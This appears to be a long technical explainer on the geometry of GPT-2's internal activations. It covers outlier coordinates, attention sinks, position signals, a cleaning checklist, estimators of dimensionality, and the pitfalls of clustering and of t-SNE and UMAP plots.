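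Extreme coordinates can also carry information about a task, at least after further training. In *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023) trained eight models on five yes-or-no classification tasks. They then classified each text using only the coordinate with the largest variance, by whether it exceeded a threshold. GPT-2's average accuracy fell only from 81.9 to 79.7 per cent, while BERT's fell from 83.6 to 69.4 and the smallest Pythia model's from 76.2 to 65.8. On film-review sentiment, GPT-2's accuracy fell from 91.8 to 91.7.

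The coordinate may not have encoded sentiment before training. The three largest outliers in the original GPT-2 were still the largest afterward, but training on a task may encode the answer in a coordinate that is already large. The result still makes deleting outliers risky, especially in a fine-tuned model.

Variance may be less concentrated in other models. In the models that *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) examined, the largest coordinate held about 9 per cent of the variance on average, and the top five about 19 per cent. To check that its results didn't depend on outliers, the paper clipped the top five at three standard deviations from their means. Clipping limits rare extreme values, but it would barely affect the coordinates in the example that flip between 50 and −50, because they never go more than one standard deviation from their means. Standardising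 the coordinates, or repeating the measurement without the largest ones, is a stricter check.

### The first token

Outlier coordinates are large for most tokens, but GPT-2 also has massive activations, which are extreme values that appear only at particular tokens, especially the first. Timkey and van Schijndel found that in layers 2 to 11, the activations of first tokens have an average cosine similarity above 0.99, whatever the words, compared with 0.62 for tokens at other positions. A post in ICLR Blogposts shows that in both GPT-2 and LLaMA, the first token's activation becomes very long within a few layers, stays long through the middle of the network, and shrinks near the end.

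Mingjie Sun and colleagues coined the term "massive activations" in 2024. They found that the values of these activations hardly depend on the input and that the models do not work without them, and concluded that they act like a built-in constant. They also linked massive activations to attention sinks, tokens that receive much of the attention from later tokens regardless of meaning.

A common explanation for sinks is that softmax makes a head put its weight somewhere even when no token is relevant. Putting that weight on the first token does little harm if what the head copies from there is small or always the same.

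*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes how much models depend on the first few tokens. Engineers had tried to save memory by discarding the oldest tokens. As soon as the first few were dropped, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by orders of magnitude. Keeping the first four tokens was enough to prevent this. An analysis that excludes the first token should therefore leave it in the model's input and discard only its activation.

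The same paper mentions a rival view, that the model stores information in sinks to retrieve later. *BOS Summary* (2026), on models that read both images and text, likewise cites work arguing that the sink holds global information that shapes the output. In GPT-2 the first token can't hold such information, because it attends only to itself, but a later sink, such as a full stop, could.

Discarding the first token matters most when texts differ in length. Suppose its activation has length 3,000 and always points the same way. In texts of ten tokens it adds a vector of length 300 to the average activation, and in texts of a thousand tokens it adds a vector of length 3. The difference between the two averages would include a vector of length 297 that reflects only the lengths of the texts. The first token is also an unusual place to add a steering vector, because its activation is so long.

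### How GPT-2 small builds its sink

Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, traced the sink in GPT-2 small through four steps:

1. The model adds the first position vector to the first token's embedding.
2. The first MLP turns that position vector into one with three extreme entries, at coordinates 138, 378 and 447. Each is more than 15 standard deviations from the average entry. The residual stream carries them to later layers.
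3. In later attention heads, the key matrix turns these entries into a key that points in much the same direction as the head's query bias, a fixed vector that the head adds to every query.
4. The query bias therefore raises the first token's attention score by the same amount for every later token, and softmax turns the higher score into a large share of the attention.

The algebra is short. Let $x_i$ be the normalised activation of token $i$, and write the query and key as $q_i = W_Q x_i + b_Q$ and $k_j = W_K x_j + b_K$. Then

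$$q_i \cdot k_j = (W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j) + b_Q \cdot (W_K x_j) + (\text{terms without } j)$$

Terms that are the same for every $j$ don't change the softmax, so the last terms drop out. The middle term doesn't depend on the current token $i$, so it adds a fixed amount to each earlier token's attention score. This amount is by far the largest for the first token.

To test each step, Ran-Milo and colleagues ran the model on 300 passages of 40 tokens, which included English sentences, mathematics problems and code. They measured the average attention that tokens in the second half of a passage paid to the first token, across all heads in layers 4 to 11. If those tokens had spread their attention evenly, the average would have been 0.034.

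| Change to the model | Attention to the first token |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Replace the first position vector with the second | 0.017 |
| Swap the processed position signals of tokens 1 and 2 | 0.035 |
| Swap the raw position directions in the same place | 0.557 |
| Remove all position vectors | 0.099 |
| Erase the first token's identity, keep its position | 0.561 |
| Skip every MLP | 0.283 |
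| Set all query biases to zero | 0.251 |
| Zero the key weights for coordinates 138, 378 and 447 | 0.367 |
| Zero the key weights for three random coordinates | 0.563 |

The first position vector causes the sink, which disappears when the vector is removed. Erasing the word itself changes nothing. The two swaps show that later layers depend on what the first MLP computes from the position vector, not on the raw vector.

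The rest of the circuit explains only part of the effect. With every query bias at zero, attention to the first token is still 0.251, over seven times the even share. Ran-Milo and colleagues acknowledge that there must be other contributors. The offset is a plausible one, since it gives all queries a common part that would act just like a query bias. They didn't test this in GPT-2, although they suggest that models without query biases might work similarly.

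Their account of the second step is also approximate, since it covers only the first MLP. There, the predicted position signal has a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the real one at the first token, but for the whole first layer, including attention and normalisation, the median is 0.76.

### Newer models get there by other routes

Llama models have neither position vectors nor query biases, yet they have strong sinks. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, worked out how this happens in the Llama and Qwen families. The first token attends only to itself, so attention acts on it as a fixed linear map, which no other token experiences in quite the same way. In the early layers this map turns almost any first token towards one particular direction $s$. An early MLP then responds to that direction with an output of roughly

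$$\lambda\,(s\cdot x)^2$$

in a few coordinates, where $\lambda$ is very large. The square arises because these MLPs multiply two linear functions of the activation together. Twice the alignment with $s$ gives four times the output, so the few tokens that line up well get enormous values and the rest get almost nothing. Near the end of the network, other layers write the opposite values and cancel them.

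When Sun and colleagues put vocabulary items first in a text, between 98.4 and 99.9 per cent of them produced massive activations, depending on the model. Full stops and line breaks sometimes produce them later in a text, because in early layers they attend mostly to themselves, as a first token does.

When a token has massive activations, a few coordinates make up nearly all of its activation's length. Normalisation divides by that length, which shrinks the other coordinates to almost zero. All such tokens therefore end up with nearly the same normalised activation, and so nearly the same key. A head can attend to all of them just by learning queries that match that key.

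Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, also found that massive activations appear at a single layer (layer 7 in Qwen3-4B) and that sinks begin in the next layer. They attribute the jump mainly to the MLP and partly to the normalisation step just before it. The details are still in dispute. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that one 2026 explanation holds for only a few models, and that a single input coordinate to the MLP determines whether massive activations appear.

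Sinks and massive activations usually occur together, but each can occur without the other. Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch, changing one part of the design or training at a time. Their sink ratio measures how common strong sinks are among the attention heads.

| Version | Sink ratio | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 46.0% | 3,818 | 10.1 |
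| Normalise layer outputs, and inputs only for queries and keys | 42.0% | 92 | 10.0 |
| Let each head scale its output up or down | 6.4% | 186 | 10.1 |
| Train only on predictions at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 13.0% | 38,470 | 10.1 |

The second version has sinks but almost no massive activations. The last has far fewer sinks, and its massive activations are far larger. The third supports the softmax explanation, because a head that can reduce its own output doesn't have to put unneeded attention on the first token. None of these changes made the model noticeably worse at predicting text.

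So the coordinates and the circuit from GPT-2 small won't carry over to a newer model. Plotting activation length against position is still a useful precaution, because it shows any tokens whose activations are far longer than the rest.

### Position and depth

GPT-2 has a learned vector for each of 1,024 positions. These vectors follow a regular curve, which Yedidia's *GPT-2′s positional embedding matrix is a helix* (2023) describes as a spiral. According to Gibson (2025), their lengths vary only moderately after the first 100 positions. The vectors occupy few dimensions, roughly at right angles to the token embeddings.

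A spiral is a convenient shape for comparing positions. Points spaced evenly around a circle of radius $r$, at angle $\omega t$ for position $t$, have dot products

$$p_t \cdot p_s = r^2\cos\big(\omega(t-s)\big)$$

These depend only on how far apart the two positions are, so a head could use the same weights to find the previous token anywhere in a text.

The curve persists well into the network. ICLR Blogposts averaged GPT-2's middle-layer activations over 128 book passages to get one vector per position, then plotted every pair of the first six principal components. All fifteen plots show a clear pattern. Comparing the openings of articles with their endings would therefore show a difference in activations even if both contained the same kind of writing.

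To measure how much position contributes, run many texts of equal length and split each activation into four parts:

$$x_{c,t} = m + \text{pos}_t + \text{ctx}_c + r_{c,t}$$

Here $m$, the offset, is the mean activation over all texts and positions. The position part $\text{pos}_t$ is the average activation at position $t$ over all texts, minus $m$. The context part $\text{ctx}_c$ is the average activation in text $c$ over all positions, minus $m$. The remainder $r_{c,t}$ is what is left, including most of what is specific to the token. This is the arithmetic of a two-way analysis of variance. The average squared lengths of $\text{pos}_t$, $\text{ctx}_c$ and $r_{c,t}$ add up to the total variance, so each accounts for a definite share of it.

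Subtracting $\text{pos}_t$ removes position but keeps a text's topic, which is mostly in $\text{ctx}_c$. But estimating $\text{pos}_t$ requires many texts. With only ten, about a tenth of the variance would appear to come from position even if position had no effect on the activations, because an average over ten texts is still noisy. Real differences in the text can also make the averages vary by position, since articles tend to open with names and dates.

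Random tokens avoid that last problem. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) used 32 sequences, each with a start marker and 127 random tokens, and averaged the middle-layer activations at each position. The Pythia models it tested have no position vectors, but their stream still carried position. Random tokens are far from ordinary text, so the position part may differ somewhat from the one in normal use.

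ICLR Blogposts also found a position pattern in LLaMA, but there the early positions form a long tail that leads into a dense cloud. This may be because later tokens average over more predecessors. An average of $t$ independent vectors shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{t}$, so it halves between positions 1 and 4 but changes by only 2 per cent between 100 and 104. LLaMA's own method of encoding position could also explain the shape, and we can't tell from the plots which explanation is right.

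Activations also get longer with depth. With random tokens as input, GPT-2's activations are about 110 times longer at the last layer than at the input. Later layers must write longer vectors, or vectors that reinforce one another, because adding vectors of equal length at right angles would produce much less growth. In GPT-2 small, the input is the sum of two vectors and the final activation is the sum of 26, so the activation would grow only by a factor of $\sqrt{13}$, or 3.6. In GPT-2 XL the factor would be 7. Conjecture found that the weights that write to the stream grow from layer to layer in GPT-2 small and medium, though much less in large and XL.

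On ordinary text, ICLR Blogposts found that activation length grows gradually across layers, then jumps in the last block. The first token's activation length instead has a long plateau in the middle layers, so including that token can hide the trend. A 110-fold difference in length is a 12,000-fold difference in squared length, so principal components computed over all layers at once would mostly describe the last few layers. Scaling every activation to length 1 first, as ICLR Blogposts did when comparing layers, removes this effect.

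### A cleaning checklist

The order of these steps matters, because each one affects the averages that later steps use.

1. Put GPT-2's end-of-text marker before every text, run the model, and discard the marker's activation. The marker then becomes the sink, and no real word is lost.
2. Plot length against position and token type. Set aside any other tokens with massive activations, and say how many there were.
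3. Analyse one layer at a time, or scale activations to length 1 before comparing layers.
4. Compare texts at matching positions, or subtract a position average estimated from many other texts.
5. Subtract the mean. If the activations form separate groups, also try subtracting each group's own mean.
6. List each coordinate's mean, variance and contribution to the average cosine. Rudman and colleagues call a coordinate an outlier if its variance is at least five times the average, which is a reasonable threshold for flagging it.
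7. Repeat the measurement with standardised coordinates, and again with the flagged coordinates left out.

Standardising before removing the first token can shrink a coordinate's variation among ordinary tokens almost to nothing. Suppose a coordinate has a standard deviation of 1 among ordinary tokens but reaches 3,000 at one token in a thousand. Its overall standard deviation is then about 95, so standardising divides its ordinary variation by about 95.

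It's best to report the main result both raw and after each step, because every step can remove something real. An extreme coordinate may contain the information a classification task needs, and a difference between positions may reflect how people open an article. If two kinds of text stop looking different once the first token is removed, the difference was probably in text length. If the difference appears only after standardising, it lies in the many small coordinates, and a few large ones were hiding it. Reporting each step also makes it harder to try combinations of steps until one gives the desired result. Even if steps 3 to 7 are treated as on-off choices, there are 32 versions of the analysis, so researchers should choose the steps before looking at the results.

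## Counting dimensions and finding clusters

An activation in GPT-2 small has 768 coordinates, but the activations could occupy far fewer dimensions. There are two ways to count these dimensions. Embedding dimensionality is the number of straight directions needed to hold most of the variance, and intrinsic dimensionality is the number of directions in which an activation differs from its near neighbours. These are the terms used in a neuroscience review, *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity* (2021).

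The number of straight directions that hold most of the variance can be larger or smaller than the intrinsic dimension. A circle needs two straight directions, but its intrinsic dimension is 1 because a point on it can only move forwards or backwards. Similarly, GPT-2's position vectors form a spiral that takes up several directions, but you can specify a place on it with a single number. A long, narrow strip of paper has an intrinsic dimension of 2, but nearly all its variance lies along its length.

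### How many straight directions hold the variance

The eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, listed from largest to smallest, are the variance spectrum. The participation ratio turns this list into one number:

$$\text{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

If $D$ eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the ratio is exactly $D$. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) describes the ratio as a soft count of the non-zero eigenvalues. The paper cites earlier work in which that many leading components typically held 70 to 80 per cent of the variance.

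That rule of thumb fails badly when one component dominates. Suppose one eigenvalue is 100 and the other 767 are 1. The participation ratio is $867^2/(10{,}000+767)$, or about 70, even though the activations vary in all 768 directions. The top 70 components account for only 19 per cent of the variance, and it takes 682 to reach 90 per cent. If the largest component has a share $s$ of the variance, the ratio can't exceed $1/s^2$. For example, if one component accounts for half the variance, the ratio is at most 4, however the rest is distributed.

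GPT-2 seems to be a case like this. In *IsoScore*, Rudman, Gillman and colleagues propose a score between 0 and 1 for how evenly a cloud of points uses its dimensions. Their formula works out to a rescaled participation ratio, $(\text{PR}-1)/(d-1)$. GPT-2's activations on Wikipedia text scored so low that, by the paper's estimate, they use fewer than one dimension evenly. Their participation ratio must therefore be close to 1, its minimum.

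A few extreme tokens alone could cause this. Suppose ordinary activations have a total variance of 4,000, spread evenly over all 768 directions, and one token in a thousand lies 3,000 away from the rest, as the first token in a sequence might. Those rare tokens add about 9,000 to the variance along one direction, and the participation ratio drops from 768 to about 2. So a participation ratio computed with extreme tokens included may carry almost no information about ordinary tokens.

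Small samples also push the ratio down. The sum $\sum_i\lambda_i^2$ equals the average of $(x_i\cdot x_j)^2$ over pairs of centred activations. In a sample of $P$ activations, one pair in every $P$ matches an activation with itself, and those terms are very large. If the activations have similar lengths, the effect is roughly

$$\frac{1}{\text{PR}_{\text{measured}}} \approx \frac{1}{\text{PR}_{\text{true}}} + \frac{1}{P}$$

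Chun and colleagues' version has another term for brain recordings, which capture only some of the neurons. In a language model we can read every coordinate, so we don't need that term. If the true value is 200, a sample of 200 activations would give about 100, 2,000 would give about 182, and 20,000 about 198. Chun and colleagues correct this bias by leaving out the terms in which the same activation appears more than once.

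### How many directions the neighbours vary in

The usual estimator of intrinsic dimension, TWO-NN, needs only two distances for each activation: $r_1$ to its nearest neighbour and $r_2$ to its second nearest. Suppose the activations around a point fill a $k$-dimensional patch evenly. The number inside a ball of radius $r$ then grows as $r^k$. Given $r_2$, the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius $r_2$, so the chance that it lies within $r_2/\mu$ of the centre is $(1/\mu)^k$. In other words,

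$$P\left(\frac{r_2}{r_1} > \mu\right) = \mu^{-k}$$

This means that $\log(r_2/r_1)$ follows an exponential distribution with mean $1/k$. To estimate $k$, average the log ratio over $n$ activations and take the reciprocal:

$$\hat{k} = \frac{n}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log(r_{2,i}/r_{1,i})}$$

An average log ratio of 0.05 gives a dimension of 20, and the second-nearest neighbour is typically about 5 per cent further away than the nearest. The difference would be about 65 per cent in 2 dimensions and 0.13 per cent in 768.

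*Latent Thinking Optimization* (2025) describes a version that fits a straight line instead. It sorts the ratios and plots $-\log(1-F_j)$ against the log of the $j$-th ratio, where $F_j$ is the fraction of ratios up to the $j$-th. The points should lie on a line through the origin with slope $k$. The largest ratio must be left out because its $F_j$ is 1, which makes the logarithm infinite. A bend in the plot is a sign that the patch isn't evenly filled.

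TWO-NN largely ignores how far a cloud of points stretches in each direction. In one of Rudman and colleagues' tests of existing measures, a two-dimensional Gaussian had 75 times as much variance in one direction as in the other. A related estimator still gave an intrinsic dimension of 2.0, while the participation ratio was about 1.03. Neither value is wrong, but they measure different things, so one can't be used to check the other.

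A less obvious problem is that neighbours in high dimensions aren't very near. Halving the distance to the nearest neighbour in 20 dimensions takes $2^{20}$, or about a million, times as many activations, so in practice the estimate describes a fairly coarse scale. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, tested estimators on data of known dimension and found that they underestimate it, and that the error grows much larger as the true dimension rises.

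### The figures for GPT-2

In *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Mabrok (2026) ran six models on Wikipedia passages and estimated the intrinsic dimension at every layer. Mabrok used TWO-NN and a maximum-likelihood estimator based on the same idea but using more neighbours. The table gives the highest value at any layer after the embeddings.

| Model | Width of an activation | TWO-NN | Maximum likelihood |
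|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 768 | 19.2 | 23.1 |
| OPT-125M | 768 | 19.5 | 25.0 |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 21.7 | 27.0 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 20.2 | 27.0 |
| OPT-1.3B | 2,048 | 20.9 | 29.1 |
| Pythia-1B | 2,048 | 22.1 | 29.8 |

In all six models, the estimated dimension rose to a peak in the middle layers and then fell. Some of this agreement may come from the method, since every estimate used only about 1,800 activations per layer.

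Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, found a different pattern in GPT-2 small. They added each of 1,000 tokens to the end of each of 100 prompts, then measured the dimension of each prompt's 1,000 final-token activations. The average dimension was highest at layer 1, at 20.8. It fell to 16.7 by layer 4, rose slightly to 17.7 at layer 6, and was 15.6 at layer 11 and 16.4 at layer 12.

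These results are compatible because Nikolaou and colleagues changed only the last token, while Mabrok's passages also differed in context. Attention brings more of that context into each activation in later layers, which could be why only his estimates peak in the middle layers.

A much lower figure for GPT-2, about 7 dimensions, is attributed to Cai and colleagues. If the figure is right, sample size may explain much of the gap. Rudman and colleagues replicated that set-up with clouds of millions of tokens, about a thousand times as many as in Mabrok's. In a sample that large, an activation's nearest neighbours will often be the same word in a similar context.

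Schulte and Rügamer have a more basic objection to interpreting changes in estimated dimension across layers. A function that can stretch distances only by a limited factor can't raise the true dimension of its input. Nearly all network layers have this limit, yet estimates usually rise in the early layers, including in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Schulte and Rügamer conclude that the estimates don't track the true dimension even in relative terms.

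In a language model, the theorem doesn't rule out a real rise in the dimension of one token's activations, because attention adds information from other tokens, so each activation depends on more than that token's previous activation. GPT-2 can also read only finitely many texts, so its activations are strictly a finite set of points, which has dimension zero at every layer. The estimators measure how neighbour distances behave at the scale of the sample. A layer can change that without changing the true dimension, for example by widening a strip that was too thin to notice. A peak can therefore be reported as a fact about neighbour distances, but it isn't evidence that the model has added dimensions.

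### Repeated words

Intrinsic dimension also depends on how often words repeat in the sample. In *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026) took samples of 10,000 activations from Qwen3-8B, each from a noun at the end of a text. Every context was different, but the number of different nouns in a sample ranged from one, repeated 10,000 times, to 10,000, each occurring once. Their main estimator, GRIDE, resembles TWO-NN but compares the distances to the $(k/2)$-th and $k$-th nearest neighbours.

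Suppose there are $N$ activations of $n$ nouns, with $m = N/n$ for each noun, and activations of the same noun are close together.

- If $k < m$, both neighbours can be the same noun. The estimate describes how one word's activation varies with context.
- If $k/2 \ge m$, both neighbours must be other nouns. The estimate describes how different words are laid out.
- In between, it mixes the two.

The change should therefore begin at $n = N/k$, and Osman and colleagues found that it did at all six scales they tried and in seven other models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. Samples with fewer nouns gave higher estimates while the neighbours were the same noun, but lower estimates once the neighbours were other nouns.

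This can reverse a finding. With $k = 128$, nouns appeared to have a much higher dimension than prepositions at nearly every layer. But the sample had over 2,600 different nouns, with about 4 activations each, and only about 43 prepositions, with over 200 each, so the test compared the layout of many nouns with the contexts of single prepositions. When Osman and colleagues used 25 words of each kind and 400 activations per word, prepositions had the higher estimated dimension.

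TWO-NN uses each activation's two nearest neighbours ($k = 2$). In running text, both neighbours of a common word like "the" can easily be other occurrences of that word, while the neighbours of a word that occurs only once must be different words. An average over running text mixes these two kinds of estimate in proportions that depend on the sample's length. The best remedy is to take the same number of activations for every word and report that number.

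Exact copies are a worse problem because the distance to the nearest neighbour is zero, which makes the ratio unusable. This happens in GPT-2 when texts open with the same token, since their activations at the first position are identical. Duplicates need to be removed before any of this analysis.

An average dimension can also hide differences between parts of the embedding space. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) estimated the dimension around individual tokens' embeddings. Tokens with a lower dimension had more coherent neighbours. The neighbours of "But", for example, included "Yet", "However" and "nevertheless", whereas some tokens with a higher dimension had neighbours that shared only a first letter. Each token's estimated dimension was similar across the GPT-2 family.

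### What a low dimension says about storage

Mabrok divides the intrinsic dimension by the width of the activation and calls the result utilisation, which is 2.5 per cent for GPT-2 small. The whole set of activations can still use all 768 dimensions, because activations near one point may vary in 20 directions and activations near another in 20 different ones. A single direction can also hold any number of distinct values, as long as later layers can distinguish them.

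Nikolaou and colleagues provide direct evidence that low-dimensional activations needn't lose information. They proved that different prompts almost certainly produce different final-token activations when a model starts from random weights and is trained with ordinary gradient descent. They compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts in each of several models, including GPT-2, and found no pair with matching activations. From GPT-2 small's activations for every token at one layer, they recovered 100 texts of 20 tokens each without error.

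They also found that layers of GPT-2 with a lower intrinsic dimension kept activations further apart, with a correlation of −0.60. I would be a bit careful with this correlation, because it covers only twelve layers and distances grow with depth anyway. The recovery result is stronger, but it shows only that the activations contain the information. Their algorithm recovers it by running the model again on candidate tokens, which a later layer can't do.

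*Less is More* reports that drops in a language model's average local dimension during training or fine-tuning tend to accompany and predict better performance.

### Finding clusters with k-means

K-means is the simplest way to look for groups. Given a chosen number of clusters $K$, it places $K$ centres, assigns each activation to its nearest centre, and moves each centre to the average of its activations. It repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. The result depends on where the centres start, so it's worth running k-means several times and checking that the clusters agree.

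K-means will divide any cloud into $K$ clusters, even one with no groups in it, so we also need a quality score. A common one is the silhouette. For each activation, let $a$ be its average distance to the rest of its own cluster and $b$ its average distance to the nearest other cluster:

$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

Values near 1 mean tight, well-separated clusters, and values near 0 mean that the clusters overlap or touch.

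In high dimensions, the silhouette can be misleadingly low. For example, two round clusters with a standard deviation of 1 in each of 768 directions and centres 10 apart barely overlap, because the midpoint is five standard deviations from either centre. But two members of the same cluster are about 39.2 apart and two members of different clusters about 40.4, so the silhouette is only 0.03. K-means would get about 0.02 even from a Gaussian cloud with the same mean and covariance, which has no clusters. A better check is to project new activations onto the line between the two centres. Real clusters give two humps with a gap between them, while the Gaussian gives one hump.

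Extreme tokens can also dominate k-means if the data isn't cleaned first. In the earlier example, where one token in a thousand is 3,000 away from the rest, the best division into two clusters puts the extreme tokens in one and everything else in the other, because that removes 9,000 of the total variance of 13,000. This might be why tokens could leave the smaller of Cai and colleagues' two GPT-2 clusters when their context changed.

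Clusters also affect measures of dimension. If activations form two tight clusters far apart, most of the variance lies along the line between them, which lowers the participation ratio. *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers* (2024) argues more generally that a perfectly even spread, as IsoScore measures it, rules out clusters.

### Regions with their own directions

K-means gives each cluster a centre but says nothing about its shape. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, used mixtures of factor analysers, which also give each region a few directions of its own. For an activation in region $k$, the model is

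$$x = \mu_k + W_k z + \epsilon$$

Here $\mu_k$ is the region's centre, the columns of $W_k$ are its directions, $z$ says how far the activation lies along each of them, and $\epsilon$ is independent noise in each coordinate. With $z$ drawn from a standard normal distribution and $\Psi$ the diagonal covariance matrix of the noise, each region is a Gaussian with covariance $C_k = W_k W_k^\top + \Psi$. If $\pi_k$ is the share of activations in region $k$, the probability that $x$ belongs to it is

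$$R_k(x) = \frac{\pi_k\, \mathcal{N}(x \mid \mu_k, C_k)}{\sum_i \pi_i\, \mathcal{N}(x \mid \mu_i, C_i)}$$

Regions can therefore overlap, and a long, thin region can stay whole where k-means might split it. The method also needs fewer numbers per region than a full covariance matrix would. In Llama-3.1-8B, whose activations have 4,096 coordinates, ten directions take about 41,000 numbers, while a full covariance matrix takes about 8.4 million.

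Shafran and colleagues trained mixtures of 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions at two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They initialised each mixture with k-means centres and trained it on 100 million activations. They gave every region ten directions, partly to keep training manageable, so ten isn't a measurement of intrinsic dimension. The individual directions don't mean much by themselves, because rotating them within their subspace leaves $C_k$ unchanged.

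Some regions were narrow and others broad. One narrow region in Llama covered the token "National". Its centre raised the probability of words like "Association", "Institute" and "Museum", while its directions separated sports leagues, historic registers and political committees. A broad region covered film and fiction genres, with directions for fantasy, television series, and spy and detective stories. Variation was more often about syntax and form in narrow regions, and more often about meaning in broad ones.

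With more regions, Gemma's became mostly narrow and centred on particular tokens, while most of Llama's stayed broad even with 32,000. Shafran and colleagues suggest that differences in normalisation and attention may be the reason. But the models also differ in size, vocabulary and training data, and comparing only two models can't show which of these differences matter. GPT-2's regions might not look like either model's.

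A single concept often covered several regions. Shafran and colleagues used a language model to judge whether 670 regions from the 8,000-region mixtures each shared a theme with their three nearest neighbours. At least one neighbour did in 61 per cent of cases, and all three did in 20 per cent. For example, happiness and surprise had separate regions in a wider neighbourhood of emotions. How meaningful these percentages are depends on how often the model would judge two random regions to share a theme.

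They also compared the mixtures with sparse autoencoders. Weighted by length, 96 per cent of a mixture's description of an activation was interpretable, against 29 per cent for the autoencoders. This comparison probably overstates the mixtures' advantage. A region's centre includes the offset that all activations share, so when the centre is labelled correctly, the offset's length also counts as interpretable. In addition, people assessed the mixtures' local part, while a language model assessed the autoencoders' features.

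Better evidence comes from experiments that change part of an activation and check whether the model's answer changes as it should. Shafran and colleagues did this in Gemma with facts about which continent a city is in, and the mixture scored 85.7 while a sparse autoencoder scored 71.7. Using only the mixture's centres gave a score of 86. On multiple-choice questions, where the model has to keep track of which option is right, using only the centres lowered the mixture's score from 80 to 39. So the region an activation is in can be enough to identify a continent, but the position of an answer depends on where the activation lies within its region. The centres can also be targets for steering.

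### Clusters in a two-dimensional plot

A two-dimensional plot is a poor substitute for this analysis because it can both hide clusters and invent them. The first two principal components may not be the directions that separate the groups. In the example of two clusters 10 apart, the variance along the line between them is about 26. If two other directions each have a variance of 100, a plot of the first two components will show a single cloud.

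UMAP, another popular method, tries to keep each point's near neighbours close together in the plot. It doesn't preserve distances between groups, and it can leave gaps where the data have none. Mabrok used it to plot final-layer activations from GPT-2 XL, OPT-1.3B and Pythia-1B, and described the tokens that the models predicted most confidently as forming tight, well-separated clusters. This is weak evidence that the activations themselves form clusters, because there were only about 1,800 of them, with up to 2,048 coordinates each. Some of the groups could be repeated words or neighbouring tokens from the same passage.

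A plot is still a good way to get ideas about clusters. Researchers can test these ideas by defining the clusters in the original activation space with one set of texts and checking them on another. They can also apply the same plotting method to Gaussian vectors with the same mean and covariance as the activations, because any clusters that appear there come from the method.

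## Comparing how the model represents different kinds of text

Researchers who find a cluster in GPT-2's activations still have to work out what it represents. They can also start with a known property, such as language, by collecting texts that share it and checking whether their activations have something in common that other texts' activations lack. Repeating this at every layer shows roughly where the property starts to affect the activations. The comparison is difficult because texts that share one property usually share other things too, such as particular words or the same last token.

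Jorgensen ran seven experiments of this kind on GPT-2 small, large and XL, using three procedures that answer different questions.

### Singular values and reconstruction

The first procedure measures how much the activations vary within one dataset:

1. Collect $N$ texts with the same number of tokens.
2. Run the model and store the activations from one layer in a table $X$, one row per activation.
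3. Normalise $X$ and compute $X^\top X$.
4. Plot the singular values of this matrix from largest to smallest.

If the values fall quickly, a few directions are enough to describe the dataset. Jorgensen takes this as a sign that the shared property predicts the activations well. But the values don't identify those directions, so two datasets can have the same values even if their activations lie at right angles to each other.

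The second procedure does compare directions. It takes the $k$ leading singular vectors of a target dataset as the columns of $V$, projects each activation $x$ from another dataset onto them, and computes the relative error:

$$\frac{\lVert x - VV^\top x\rVert}{\lVert x\rVert}$$

Jorgensen calls this fraction the reconstruction accuracy but treats higher values as closer matches, so the plotted score is presumably one minus the error or something similar.

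A bigger problem is that the procedure doesn't subtract the offset. In the earlier example, the offset made up 6,000 of an activation's squared length of 10,000. Suppose the target texts also share a component with a squared length of 900, at right angles to the offset. With $k=1$, the leading direction is roughly the target's average activation, and the error is about 0.56 for the target texts and 0.69 for unrelated ones. With the offset subtracted first, the errors are about 0.88 and 1, so the leading direction no longer captures any of the unrelated texts' activations. The mean subtracted should be that of ordinary text, because subtracting the target's own mean would also remove the shared component.

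### What a t-SNE plot preserves

The third procedure, t-SNE, draws high-dimensional points in two dimensions. It starts by turning distances between activations into probabilities:

$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp(-\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(-\lVert x_i-x_k\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2)}$$

The algorithm chooses each $\sigma_i$ so that every activation has about the same effective number of neighbours, called the perplexity. It gives each pair of points in the plot a probability proportional to $1/(1+\lVert y_i-y_j\rVert^2)$, then moves the points until these probabilities match those for the activations as well as possible. It penalises separating close neighbours much more heavily than putting distant activations side by side, so the plot mostly preserves neighbourhoods.

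*t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) shows that a t-SNE plot can't reveal how well separated the clusters are in the original data. If we add a constant $C$ to every squared distance, the numerator and every term in the denominator of t-SNE's similarity formula shrink by the same factor, $e^{-C/2\sigma_i^2}$, which cancels. If squared distances are 100 within groups and 200 between them, for example, adding 10,000 to all of them lowers the silhouette from 0.29 to 0.005, but t-SNE produces the same plots. This matters for activations because independent variation in hundreds of coordinates adds roughly the same amount to every squared distance.

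Bergam and colleagues also found that t-SNE often places extreme outliers inside ordinary clusters, so a first token with an enormous activation might look unremarkable in the plot.

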